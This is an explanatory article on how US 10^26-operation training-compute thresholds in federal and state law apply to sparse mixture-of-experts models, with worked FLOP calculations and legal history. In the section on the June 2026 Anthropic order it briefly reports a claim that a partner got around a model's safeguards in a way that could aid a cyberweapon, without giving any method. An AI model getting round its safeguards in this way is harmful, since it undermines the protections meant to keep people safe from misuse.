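# How US federal and state 10^26-operation thresholds apply to sparse AI models

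## What is a sparse model, and how are its training operations counted?

A training-compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model above which a legal rule applies. Four US texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros: the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the export control on model weights that the same department created in January 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. An operation is one addition or one multiplication. Operations are fairly easy to count for a conventional model, because the whole model is used on every piece of text. A sparse model uses only some of its parts on each piece, so its count can differ twentyfold depending on whether one includes only the parts used or all of them.

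A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters (export regulators mostly call them weights), in a fixed arrangement called its architecture. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds in data, measures how far the outputs are from what they should be, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Most training usually happens in pretraining, where the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the parameters are adjusted to favor answers that earned high grades.

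Lawmakers chose training operations largely because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and knows it before release. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the number is inexpensive to calculate and that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the export control, called operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. But it said the correlation holds "given a fixed model architecture", and sparsity changes the architecture. Heim and Koessler also consider the proxy imperfect and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

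### One mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention adds information from surrounding tokens to each token's representation, and a feed-forward network then processes each representation separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network, so enlarging that network adds work for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, the main kind of sparse model, replaces that network with a pool of separate feed-forward networks called experts, and a small component called the router selects which experts process each token.

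Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report on the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, trace a token through such a layer. The token arrives as a vector, a list of numbers. The router scores all N experts against that vector and selects the K with the highest scores. The software sends the vector to those K experts and each computes an output. The layer then multiplies every output by a weight that the router supplied and adds the results together:

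output = sum over the K chosen experts of (router weight × expert's output)

The remaining N − K experts do no arithmetic for that token. In Tao and colleagues' example, N is 128 and K is 4, so 124 experts are inactive. The selection applies to only one token in one layer. The next token may go to four different experts, and the tokens in a batch of text can together use all 128. Training therefore still shapes experts that are inactive for a given token.

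Some parts are always on. Every token passes through attention, through the router itself and, in many designs, through a shared expert that works alongside the chosen ones. This gives two measures of size. Total parameters are every learned number in the model, and active parameters are those used for one token. In the simplified accounting of Tao and colleagues:

total parameters = always-on parameters + N × parameters per expert

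active parameters = always-on parameters + K × parameters per expert

Part of a sparse model is always active, so a model that uses 4 of its 128 experts (about 3 percent) uses more than that share of its parameters.

### Where the factor of six comes from

Developers and regulators usually estimate training operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of six comes from matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the operations.

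When a token passes forward through the model, the computer performs two operations for each parameter the token uses: it multiplies the parameter by one of the token's numbers, then adds the product to a running sum. Chips often perform both as one instruction, called a multiply-accumulate, so a careless count could come out at half the proper figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's documentation for its database of AI models, counts the pair as two operations, which matches how chip performance is normally reported.

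After the forward pass comes the backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by researchers then at Google DeepMind, gives the derivation. Let A be a matrix holding t tokens with p numbers each, and let B be a matrix of p × m parameters. The forward pass computes C = AB, which takes 2 × t × p × m operations. The backward pass needs two further products. One shows how the error changes with the parameters in B, and it tells the training procedure how to adjust them. The other shows how the error changes with the inputs in A, and the layer below needs it for its own calculation. Each is again a matrix multiplication with 2 × t × p × m operations. Since p × m is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens, the three products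 add up to

2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

Running a finished model takes only the forward two.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave an early and much-cited statement of the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The estimate is approximate mainly because it omits the comparisons between tokens in attention, which involve no parameters. These comparisons grow with the length of the text that the model takes in at once. According to the textbook, for a typical model whose vectors have about 8,000 numbers, they equal all the other work only when that length reaches roughly 64,000 tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the simple formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25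 from a detailed calculation. An error of about 6 percent will rarely matter unless a model is very near a threshold.

### Why the active parameters go into the formula

The derivation assumes that every parameter is used on every token, which is true of a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router did not choose for a token performs no multiplications in the forward pass. It also contributed nothing to the output, so there is no error to trace back through it in the backward pass. Its parameters therefore add none of the six operations for that token. If the aim is to count the arithmetic that the computer performed, the formula must use only the active parameters.

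The active-parameter count is an estimate of training operations based only on the parameters used for each token. The total-parameter count is the same estimate based on all the model's parameters, as if every expert had processed every token.

Technical practice is settled on counting only active parameters. Erben and colleagues put only these into the formula. For a finer kind of sparsity, in which a fixed share of the parameters in each small block is zero, they likewise count only operations on the non-zero parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes six times the active parameters as a "widely adopted heuristic" for the operations per token. Developers reporting to regulators also count only active parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts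 models, uses the parameters active per token when it applies the formula under the European Union's AI Act, which has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

Two kinds of arithmetic involve experts that a token never reaches. One is the router's scoring of every expert, including the ones it rejects. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) counts these operations separately and finds them negligible when the number of experts is small relative to the length of the token's vector, which is usually the case. The *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, would let developers leave the router out if all such shortcuts together change the total by less than 5 percent.

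The other exception is updating the parameters. After each batch of tokens, the training software revises all of the model's parameters, so the number of operations depends on total parameters, as Tao and colleagues point out. But this happens once per batch, not once per token, and batches are large. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and each update takes 20 operations per parameter. With batches of 10 million tokens, training on 20 trillion tokens requires 2 million updates, or 4 × 10^19 operations. The operation count based on active parameters is about 150,000 times as large.

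Developers do not all mean the same thing by "active" parameters. Tao and colleagues caution that published parameter counts are often rounded and that developers differ over whether to include, for example, the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, and one reason to do so is that looking up an entry in a table takes no multiplication. A reader may therefore not know which parameters a published active count includes.

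### Three invented models

Models A, B and C below are invented, with round numbers to show the effect of the choice. Each uses 5 percent of its parameters for a given token, which is realistic because most of the 2026 models in a survey table by Tao and colleagues use between 3 and 10 percent.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Active-parameter count | Total-parameter count |
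|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| B | 4 trillion | 200 billion | 60 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^27 |
| C | 6 trillion | 300 billion | 80 trillion | 1.44 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^27 |

Using active parameters, the training operation count for A is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24. Using total parameters, 10^12 replaces 5 × 10^10, and the count is twenty times as large, at 1.2 × 10^26. A could, for instance, have 128 experts per layer and use 4 of them. Its always-on parts would then hold about 19 billion parameters, and each expert would hold about 7.7 billion across all layers. The always-on parts and four experts add up to 50 billion parameters, while the always-on parts and all 128 experts add up to a trillion.

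Whether model A exceeds the threshold depends only on the counting method. Counted by active parameters, its training used about a seventeenth of the threshold amount; counted by total parameters, it used a fifth more than the threshold. Model B also exceeds the threshold only when counted by total parameters, but its active-parameter count is 72 percent of the threshold, so smaller disagreements about what to include could also put it above. Model C exceeds the threshold under either method.

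Estimating training operations from the hardware provides a check on A's larger figure. This method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training and the fraction of peak speed achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20 to 60 percent for language models. If A's chips performed 6 × 10^24 operations at only 20 percent of peak speed, they could have performed at most 3 × 10^25 in the same time. That is a quarter of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations calculated from A's total parameters, so the larger figure cannot be the number of operations that took place in that training run. It is roughly what a dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed for the same 20 trillion tokens.

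The unused experts may still matter to the purpose of a threshold. Tao and colleagues review research that treats total parameters and computation per token as separate dimensions of scale, and predicts that well-designed mixture-of-experts models will do better than dense ones given the same number of training operations. If so, A would probably be more capable than a dense model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and someone who wants the threshold to track capability has some reason to find the active-parameter count too low. This is an argument for a different measure or a different threshold, but it doesn't change the number of operations A's chips performed.

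## What do the four definitions say, and which are in force?

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the four instruments in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The proposed federal reporting rule lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The Commerce Department never enforced the federal export control and removed it from its regulations on November 19, 2026. The federal wording still matters for sparse models because both states adopted some of it, and because it came with official notes on how to count operations, which the state definitions lack.

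The table has five rows because the executive order and the rule proposed under it use different words.

| Text | What it measures | Amount | Other conditions on the model | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | Computing power used to train a model | Greater than 10^26 | Potential "dual-use foundation model" | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Revoked January 2025 |
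| Proposed reporting rule, section 702.7 | One "AI model training run" | More than 10^26 | None for the first notification | US persons and companies, and anyone located in the US | Proposal only |
| Model-weight control, entry 4E091 | Training of the model whose weights change hands | More than 10^26 | Weights not openly published | Exporters, re-exporters and those who transfer weights within a foreign country | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |
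| SB 53, section 22757.11 | Original training plus later modification | Greater than 10^26 | Foundation model | Frontier developers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Original training plus later modification | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | Frontier developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations falls outside every row. That hardly matters in practice, because estimates of training operations are only approximate.

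### The executive order and the proposed reporting rule

President Biden's October 2023 order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the order defined this term in two complementary ways. The first definition covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, were useful in many contexts, and were good (or easily made good) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second was a compute threshold in section 4.2(b). Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

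On January 26, 2024, before it had a regulation, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Its September 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have replaced the survey with quarterly notifications. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time, and said that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use" had reached.

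Proposed section 702.7 would have required a notification from anyone conducting, or planning to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The clause is not limited to dual-use foundation models. That term appears only in the questions the department would then have sent the company, which would have had 30 days to answer. In its introduction to the proposal, the department described the reporting requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models, so the clause is wider than the stated aim. The difference would seldom have mattered for language models of this size, because nearly all of them are general-purpose.

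The dual-use definition also requires that a model "contains" tens of billions of parameters. For a sparse model, this most naturally means total parameters, though examples A, B and C have tens of billions of both total and active parameters.

A note in section 702.7 instructs developers to count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". The section's clause on large computing clusters measures their speed "without sparsity", but its clause on training runs doesn't contain that phrase.

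The proposal also measured computing power per training run rather than per model. The order counted the computing power with which a model "was trained", which seems to include every stage of training, whereas a run could be a single stage. Suppose the developer of model B, whose pretraining took 7.2 × 10^25 operations counted by active parameters, then uses 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The two stages total 1.12 × 10^26 operations, but neither exceeds the threshold alone.

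Whether B's developer would have had to notify the department depends on the definition of "training or training run", which covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Pretraining and reinforcement learning could be read as two separate processes, and therefore two runs, which would keep B below the threshold. But the definition also includes techniques used in pretraining and in fine-tuning, which supports treating the whole sequence as one run. The second reading fits the order better, but the proposed text does not settle the question, and a developer who preferred the first reading could have divided its training into separate runs.

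### The model-weight control

Entry 4E091 was part of the Commerce Control List, the department's catalog of items that may need an export license. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarizes the entry as covering closed-weight models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A model is closed-weight if its developer has not published its weights for download.

The control required a license to send the weights abroad or transfer them from one party to another within a foreign country. Training a model did not by itself require a license, so a US company could have trained model C at home and sold its answers to domestic customers without one. Faegre Drinker describes a warning sign, published by the department alongside the control, in which a cloud provider trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hands over the weights. The control also covered some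 weights produced outside the United States. Under the text reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a foreign-produced item listed in 4E091 could fall under US export law if it came from certain plants abroad.

An exporter would therefore have counted the operations in training already done, whereas the reporting rule and the state laws require a forecast. The entry's technical notes on what to include in the operation count are more detailed than anything in the other texts.

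### California and New York

SB 53 went back to the order's phrase. Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition sets no minimum number of parameters and does not require the model to be dangerous. Catastrophic risk appears elsewhere in the statute, as something developers must manage.

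California's statute also settles whether later training counts, which the proposed reporting rule left open. Its computing total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Model B, with its extra reinforcement learning, is therefore a frontier model in California even if only active parameters are counted. The statute does not define "material", so it is less clear how a developer should treat many small updates over a model's life.

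Adding up the stages could, in principle, extend SB 53's duties to people who did very little of the training. Suppose a small company downloads model C, which someone else trained with 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it for a few days. The resulting model's total exceeds the threshold because it includes the original run. But SB 53 places those duties on frontier developers, and a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the specification. The small company has used only a small fraction of that amount, so on the natural reading it has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer.

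The words "intends to use" also bring a developer under the law when it begins a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, months before the total gets there. The developer of a sparse model therefore has to choose between active and total parameters at the planning stage, before there are hardware records to check the estimate.

New York amended its original definition to nearly match California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislative leaders to change it in the next session through a follow-up bill, called a chapter amendment. The act as signed combined the operation count with a training-cost test, and it had a separate provision for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped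 the cost test and adopted California's approach, which covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total. Both states put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Since the definitions match, one count should work for both states unless a court or regulator in one state reads the shared wording differently. The treatment of inactive experts is an obvious point on which readings might differ.

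### How the federal texts ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its proposed reporting rule, so section 702.7 never imposed any duties.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information, but the Defense Production Act, on which the department had based its proposal, still permits collecting it. The act lets the president require reports from industry to assess whether industry can support national defense, and an older order, Executive Order 13603, delegates that power to the department. A later administration could presumably propose a similar rule on the same authority, with or without the 10^26 threshold.

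The export control took longer to disappear. It was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. According to a May 2026 decision by GAO, the congressional audit office, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, and it declined to enforce it in the meantime.

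The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the department had still not formally rescinded the rule by updating the Code of Federal Regulations, despite its announcement. So for about eighteen months, the regulations contained a control on model weights that the responsible agency had promised not to apply. Some commentators wrote as if the rule were already gone, but a cautious exporter might still have taken it into account, because a policy of non-enforcement can change faster than a regulation can.

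The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau says it never enforced. The new rule mainly restricts the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091, the classification for model weights, among the provisions removed. Parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued in January 2025, survive, including an exception for chip manufacturing. As an interim final rule, the new rule took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, while the bureau accepts comments until January 19, 2027. Comments might lead to revisions, but for now no license requirement in the export regulations depends on how many operations went into training a model.

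### Federal preemption of the state laws

A federal law can displace, or preempt, a state law on the same subject. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws, and called for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state rules.

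This order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A president can direct federal agencies to sue a state or to attach conditions to certain grants, but setting aside a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation with preemptive force, or a court ruling. Unless one of these happens, developers have to follow SB 53 now and prepare for the RAISE Act to take effect in January.

A company that argues that state and federal rules conflict usually needs to identify a federal rule. The federal reporting rule was never adopted and the model-weight control is gone, so there is no binding federal definition at 10^26 operations for the state definitions to contradict. The government could still argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or violates the First Amendment, and neither argument depends on how operations are counted.

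### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department has used export law to take AI models off the market once, with no apparent connection to 10^26 operations. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

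The department used an "is informed" letter, with which it notifies a specific company that a given transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He calls the Anthropic order the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

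At first outsiders had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), published three days after the order, pointed to the department's power to require licenses for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and it relied on other provisions. Mayer Brown identifies two:

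- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

Neither provision contains an operation count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as imposing the requirement on the two models by name. The letter did not describe a class of models by size or training.

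The circumstances also suggest that the government was concerned with what the models could do. As Rozenshtein recounts, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, whereas a rule based on training operations would have applied to every model above the threshold.

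The department did not use 4E091, although the entry was written for advanced models and was still in the regulations that June. A good reason is that the entry covered weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers when someone sends Fable a question over the internet and receives an answer. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would have reached some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary users. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a weaker reason. It considers the use of 4E091 unlikely because the bureau had rescinded the rule in May 2025, but the bureau had only announced the rescission.

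The letter's legality is doubtful for the same reason. The department had to treat remote use of a model as an export, but Mayer Brown cites three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it. The government's best reply may be that access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule does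 not treat releasing the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The order ended before any court had to decide. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, a second letter from Lutnick removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, after what he called "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department then withdrew the remaining controls, and the models returned on July 1. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, but did not mention how the models had been trained.

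If the letter was lawful, the department can restrict a sparse model whatever its operation count. It could restrict model A, at 6 × 10^24 operations by active parameters, as readily as model C. Mayer Brown suggests the department could later publish a general control with technical parameters, so that other developers would know which thresholds concern the government. The November 2026 rule removed the only such parameter the regulations had for models.

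The administration's voluntary program for reviewing new models does not use a published operation count either. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the Anthropic letter, invites developers to submit "covered frontier models" to the government before release. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that the government will use a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered, and reads this as a possible move away from compute thresholds. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program voluntary in name only, and reports that the administration finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

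In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers as a question still unanswered. Tech Policy Press objects that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the result. An operation count at least allows that prediction, if everyone agrees on which parameters to count.

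## Does the ordinary wording count experts that were not used?

The ordinary wording almost certainly does not count experts that were not used, although none of the texts explicitly excludes them. Executive Order 14110, the proposed reporting rule, SB 53 and the RAISE Act never mention mixture-of-experts models or active parameters. The closest language is the phrase "without sparsity" in the proposed rule, which the Commerce Department used to describe the speed of chips.

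Developers of sparse models therefore have to rely on the ordinary wording. The order and SB 53 cover a model trained "using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The amendment text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition word for word. The proposed rule refers more briefly to a training run "using more than 10^26 computational operations".

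The wording can be read in two ways. On the performed-operations reading, a developer counts the additions and multiplications that the chips carried out during training. Experts that the router did not select for a token add nothing to the count for that token, so this reading gives the active-parameter count. On the as-if reading, the developer counts the arithmetic that training would have taken if every parameter had been used for every token, which gives the total-parameter count.

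For model A, the performed-operations reading gives 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. On that reading, its developer would not have had to notify the Commerce Department of the training run and has no frontier model under California's SB 53. The as-if reading gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. On this reading, the developer would have had to notify the department before training began and is a frontier developer under SB 53 today. From January 2027, it would also have to publish a transparency report before deploying A in New York and report any critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

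### The case for counting what the chips did

An operation is something a computer does. The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and defined an integer operation the same way for whole numbers. An idle expert performs no mathematical operation and assigns no value for a token routed to other experts. The order's definitions don't bind a court, because the proposed rule and the state laws don't repeat them and Trump had revoked the order before California enacted SB 53. But California reused the order's phrase, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that its legislators meant something else by "operations".

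The verbs also suggest that unused experts don't count. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on a model to pass the threshold, and the total includes "computing for the original training run". Using computing power means consuming it, and developers choose sparse designs largely to consume less.

Both the order and the proposed rule have a separate clause on large computing clusters, in which the federal drafters measured a cluster by its "theoretical maximum" speed. A cluster can therefore meet that test even while switched off. The model clause has no similar wording, and the drafters wrote only "using" there. The as-if reading would still have a developer report a theoretical maximum for the model.

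The phrase "computing power" may suggest capacity, but that would be the capacity of the hardware that trained the model. It would reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations only if A's chips had run at 5 percent of their peak speed, far below the usual rate for language models.

If the thresholds count operations performed, the count depends on how the training software runs the model. Ordinary training software for mixture-of-experts models sends each token only to its chosen experts. If a developer's program instead ran every expert on every token and discarded most of the outputs, the chips would perform close to the number of operations calculated from total parameters, but that would be unusual.

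### The case for counting every expert

The most serious argument for the as-if reading, which counts unused experts as if they had run, rests on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is a stand-in for capability, and sparse models outperform dense ones with the same operation count, then counting only the operations performed will exclude some models that the threshold was meant to cover.

That is a fair complaint about the threshold, but the order addressed it differently, by telling the Commerce Department in section 4.2(b) to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, raised the general problem in a public comment on the 2024 proposal. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and said the department might therefore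 have to lower its thresholds. Sparsity is one of several ways to get more from each operation, and if better training data had the same effect, no one would propose counting the operations it made unnecessary.

A second argument for counting unused experts misapplies the standard formula for estimating training operations, 6 × parameters × tokens. The formula doesn't specify active parameters, so a lawyer who looked it up might well insert the headline parameter count from a model's announcement. But the statutory thresholds are set in operations, and the statutes don't contain the formula. Its derivation assumes that every parameter is used for every token, and when that assumption fails, the formula gives the wrong number of operations.

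Training shaped every expert in model A, because each one processed a great many of the 20 trillion tokens. The developer therefore trained more than 5 percent of the model, so the model in question is the whole of A. But that doesn't show how much arithmetic went into training it. If a delivery company uses all 128 of its trucks over a year but has only four on the road at any moment, it burns only as much fuel as four trucks running all year.

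The as-if reading also leaves unclear which operations to count, because mixture-of-experts layers are only one way to skip arithmetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the US company Arcee that also uses a sliding window in some of its attention layers, so that those layers compare each token only with nearby ones. The reading doesn't settle whether a developer who must add back the skipped experts must also add back the skipped comparisons. Other designs send each token through the same layers several times, so that one parameter is used in more than six operations per token. For those models, a count based on total parameters would be lower than the number of operations performed, which is the kind of undercounting the as-if reading was supposed to prevent.

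The performed-operations reading is clearly stronger. It gives "using" and "operations" their usual meanings and doesn't depend on a hypothetical training run in which every expert was used. A court might be especially reluctant to assume such a run when imposing penalties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The as-if reading would become credible if a legislature or regulator explicitly adopted it, which would take only one sentence.

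### "Without sparsity"

The proposed rule's cluster clause, published in the Federal Register, covers a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". The department added "without sparsity" when it rewrote the executive order's version of the clause. It also raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

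They refer to a feature of recent chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced it with its A100 processor. The feature requires at least two of the values in every group of four in a matrix to be zero. This fixed pattern lets the chip skip the zeros and finish the multiplication in half the time. NVIDIA's specifications therefore list two peak speeds for the A100 on 16-bit numbers, 312 trillion operations per second without the feature and 624 trillion "effective" operations per second with it. The larger figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

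A cluster needs about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second if each chip is counted at 312 trillion, but about 160,000 if each is counted at 624 trillion. The words "without sparsity" mean that the lower speed applies. Otherwise, an owner of 200,000 chips could not have known whether its cluster reached the threshold.

The lower speed is also the sensible one for a clause about training. According to a technical note titled *structured sparsity*, the usual method is to train the model normally, set its least important weights to zero in the required pattern, then fine-tune the others to make up for the loss. The feature mainly helps when people run the finished model and, according to the note, does nothing for training.

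None of this applies to the count for a model. The phrase comes at the end of the cluster clause and qualifies a speed, and the model clause contains no speed. The department restated both tests in its request for public comments and again attached the phrase only to the cluster test.

Moving the department's phrase "without sparsity" into the thresholds would not support the as-if reading, which counts operations as if every expert had been used. The phrase refers to a chip feature that skips individual zeros inside a matrix, in a pattern fixed in advance. A router skips whole experts and chooses afresh for each token, and the chip runs each chosen expert by ordinary multiplication with all of that expert's parameters. A developer can train model A with the chip feature off throughout, which is "without sparsity" in the department's sense, and the chips will still perform about 6 × 10^24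 operations.

The absence of the phrase from the model clause is weak support for the performed-operations reading. The department knew how to exclude sparsity, but that doesn't show it deliberately let model developers take full advantage of it. The department was fixing an ambiguity in chip specifications. Nothing suggests that it had mixture-of-experts models in mind when it wrote either clause, and it may never have considered whether to exclude sparsity for models. Still, the proposed rule contains no instruction to ignore sparsity when counting a model's operations, so anyone who wants such an instruction has to find it elsewhere. The state laws have no cluster clause, so they offer no other place to look for one.

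The phrase has one indirect use. A developer who estimates operations from hardware needs the chips' peak speed and the fraction of it achieved. If the developer measured that fraction against the ordinary peak but then multiplied it by the doubled speed, the estimate would be double the correct figure. Misreading the specification this way would raise Model B's estimate from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold.

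The export rules for chips probably treat the feature in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints entry 3A090, which controls advanced chips partly by a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

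The A100's ordinary 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. With the sparsity feature, the score would be 9,984. One of the entry's tests is a score of 4,800 or more, just below the A100's ordinary score, which suggests the drafters were using ordinary speeds rather than doubled ones. The formula also counts multiply-accumulates, and a chip that skips a zero doesn't perform one. In any case, the score measures a chip's speed and has no bearing on how many operations went into training a model.

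### Why a multiply-accumulate counts as two

A note after the two tests in the proposed rule instructs developers to count one multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, as two operations. This affects every model, sparse or dense. Entry 3A090 uses the same convention, which is why its formula begins with a 2.

Without the note, a developer could count the multiplication and addition as one operation because chips perform them in a single instruction, and that would halve every total. The executive order's definition could instead raise the count, because it included any "assignment", which in programming means storing a value, and a multiply-accumulate ends by storing its result in D. Read literally, the order might have required counting three operations where the proposed rule required two.

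| Model (active parameters) | Pair counted as one operation | As two, under the proposed rule | As three, with the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| C | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 2.16 × 10^26 |

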